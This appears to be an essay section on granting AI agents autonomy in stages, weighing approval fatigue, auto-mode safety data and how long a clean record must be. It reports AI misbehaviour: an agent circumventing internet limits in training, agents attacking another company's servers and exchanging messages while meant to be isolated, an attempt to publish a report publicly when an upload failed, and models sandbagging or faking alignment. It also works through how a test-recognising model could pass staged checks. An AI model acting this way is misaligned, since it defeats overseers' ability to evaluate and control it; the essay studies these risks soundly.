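Having users approve an agent's actions one at a time is a poor check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests. Most commands are harmless, so this alone does not show that users are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. It also had the same commands checked by *auto mode*,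 in which a separate program reviews each action and blocks risky ones.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have blocked only six more commands than the 937 that auto mode blocked alone. The testers' attention also faded, and the share of dangerous commands they refused fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

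Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, real users would have to be more than six times as careful to match auto mode. Real users do seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions, since they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before starting work. People may well supervise better by judging one plan than by judging 100 commands.

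Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the users and their tasks.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude can't make progress, the user has to approve actions again.

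But many users never decided to give it that freedom. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu considers it a failure when an agent's authority comes from default settings without meaningful user control. Users get a notice about auto mode and can switch it off, so the criticism only partly applies. Still, after the change, a new user's agent starts with freedom based on its performance in Anthropic's tests, before the user has seen any of its work.

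### How long a record is long enough

All these schemes need some way to decide when an agent has proved itself. Suppose that it fails at a fraction *f* of its tasks and that each task is independent of the others. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If an agent's true failure rate were 1 per cent, its chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure would be 4.9 per cent, and a higher failure rate would make that chance smaller. Statisticians call the general version the *rule of three*. If an agent completes *n* tasks without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence.

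After 300 tasks without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on an agent's failure rate is about 1 per cent, so an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day could still fail ten times a day. To get the limit down to 0.1 per cent, the principal needs 3,000 tasks without a failure. If one of the 300 tasks fails, the limit rises from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If a reviewer notices only 13.6 per cent of them, as the testers did with dangerous commands, 300 tasks without a noticed failure show only that the true failure rate is below about 7 per cent.

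Repeating a test many times can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Trajectory Labs, a company working for Anthropic, hid malicious instructions in 72 scenarios to see whether agents would follow them. It ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude's newer models in auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate of such attacks below about 0.4 per cent. But ten runs of the same scenario have much in common, and counting each scenario once raises that limit to about 4 per cent. Trajectory Labs had also refined the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who refined them against the newer models might do better.

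The limit applies only to tasks like those in the record. This is a problem for anyone who starts small, because the early tasks are usually easier and safer than the ones the agent is meant to take on later. Drafting 300 letters without a mistake doesn't show that an agent can run a payroll. The principal can get better evidence by having it prepare the payroll for a few months while a person still decides what to pay. This tests the agent on the relevant work while keeping the stakes low, provided the person really checks.

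### How machines differ from people on probation

A developer can replace an AI model overnight with a new version that has no record of its own, whereas an employee who passes probation is the same person the next day. The new version probably resembles the old one in many ways, but nobody can tell from the old record which ones. Users may overlook this and carry their trust in one model over to the next, which would be consistent with the smooth growth in the length of the longest Claude Code turns.

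A principal can also run many copies of a model at the same time. This speeds up testing, since 100 copies can complete 300 tasks by doing three each. But the copies share the same flaws, so they can all fail at once. If each of 1,000 employees has a 1 per cent chance of falling for a fake email, about ten of them will. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has a flaw that makes it fall for the email, either none of its 1,000 copies will or all of them will. The expected number of mistakes is ten in both cases, but a company can recover more easily from ten than from 1,000 at once.

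Models that recognise tests are a particular problem for staged delegation. Tomašev and colleagues say that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they cite experiments in which models deliberately performed worse or pretended to share their developers' aims. Suppose that a model would misbehave in a tenth of its tasks but recognises 95 per cent of tests and behaves well in those. It would then misbehave in only 0.5 per cent of tests and have a 22 per cent chance of passing 300 in a row, whereas it would have almost no chance if it could not recognise tests.

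In the shop, a dishonest manager revealed his dishonesty early because he was impatient. An AI agent with bad aims has no obvious reason to hurry, except perhaps that its developer might replace it. If it can wait, it will pass every stage until it is close to having the autonomy it needs to pursue those aims. Nobody has shown that a deployed model plans like this, but a long record of good behaviour in small tasks would be poor evidence that it doesn't.

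In a relational contract, the prospect of future business can keep a person on probation honest, but a model has no future business of its own to lose. Its developer can lose customers or be sued, but may find out what the model did only afterwards. Reducing an AI agent's autonomy limits the damage it can do, but does not punish it the way losing a contract punishes a supplier. Granting autonomy in stages therefore works mainly by helping the principal learn what the agent is like, and hardly at all by giving the agent a reason to behave well.

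The clearest advantage of AI agents over employees is how much of their work can be recorded. A company can keep every command an agent gives and every message it sends, but would know only a little of what an employee did in a day. It can also put the agent back in the same situation with one detail changed, which is impossible with a person. There is too much for people to read, so companies mostly have to leave the reading to other AI systems, which then need records of their own.

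### Does control have a hidden cost here?

In the control game of Falk and Kosfeld, many people gave less when the principal set a minimum. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a language model plays the agent, which would be the obvious way to test whether machines react similarly. The result would be hard to interpret. A model trained on human writing might imitate an offended person, or its training data might include descriptions of the original experiment. The model also loses nothing by being generous, like the students in Jena who received a flat fee whatever they chose.

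Control also takes up the supervisor's attention, even when nobody resents it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly have to click "approve" stop looking at what they approve. Many then remove the control altogether, which leaves them less protected than a looser control they would have kept. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission requests were leading its engineers to bypass the checks.

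An obstacle can also lead an agent to choose a worse option. When Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it. Claude was only trying to finish the task, and that was enough to cause the attempt without any resentment. The failed upload was an accident, but a deliberate limit could have the same effect if it blocks the approved route and leaves others open.

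Control can also slow work down, as the accountants did in Punjab. Anthropic found that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it delivered about 25 per cent more code changes. More productive programmers may have been quicker to turn it on, so the approvals may not explain the whole difference.

### Stepping back in 2026

A principal who grants freedom in stages also has to be able to take it back. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew a long-running agent's access and later restored it. For an employee, this would have been a suspension, with a dispute over pay and perhaps a grievance lasting years. A company can return an AI agent to an earlier stage whenever it has doubts, as long as it notices the problem in time.

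That same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI worked out only afterwards that they were responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, and that agents which should have been isolated from each other had exchanged messages. The agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored.

The stakes of this test depended on what the agents could reach, which included another company's servers, even though testing is supposed to be the stage with the lowest stakes. The number of copies made things worse, because one agent's idea could spread to hundreds of others. METR could study records of the agents' messages to each other and their reasoning, which helped explain the attack but did not stop it.

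In September, according to OpenAI, an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and other work in which those models used tools. It later shelved the release of a new model planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests. OpenAI had begun releasing the model's predecessor only weeks earlier, but did not treat that decision as sufficient reason to trust the new version.

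OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had better safeguards, a condition only OpenAI can judge. Outsiders could more easily check a promise to resume after, say, 3,000 realistic tasks without an unauthorised action, if they could see the records. Even that result would show only that unauthorised actions occur in fewer than about one in 1,000 tasks, and a company running hundreds of agents could reach 1,000 tasks in a day.
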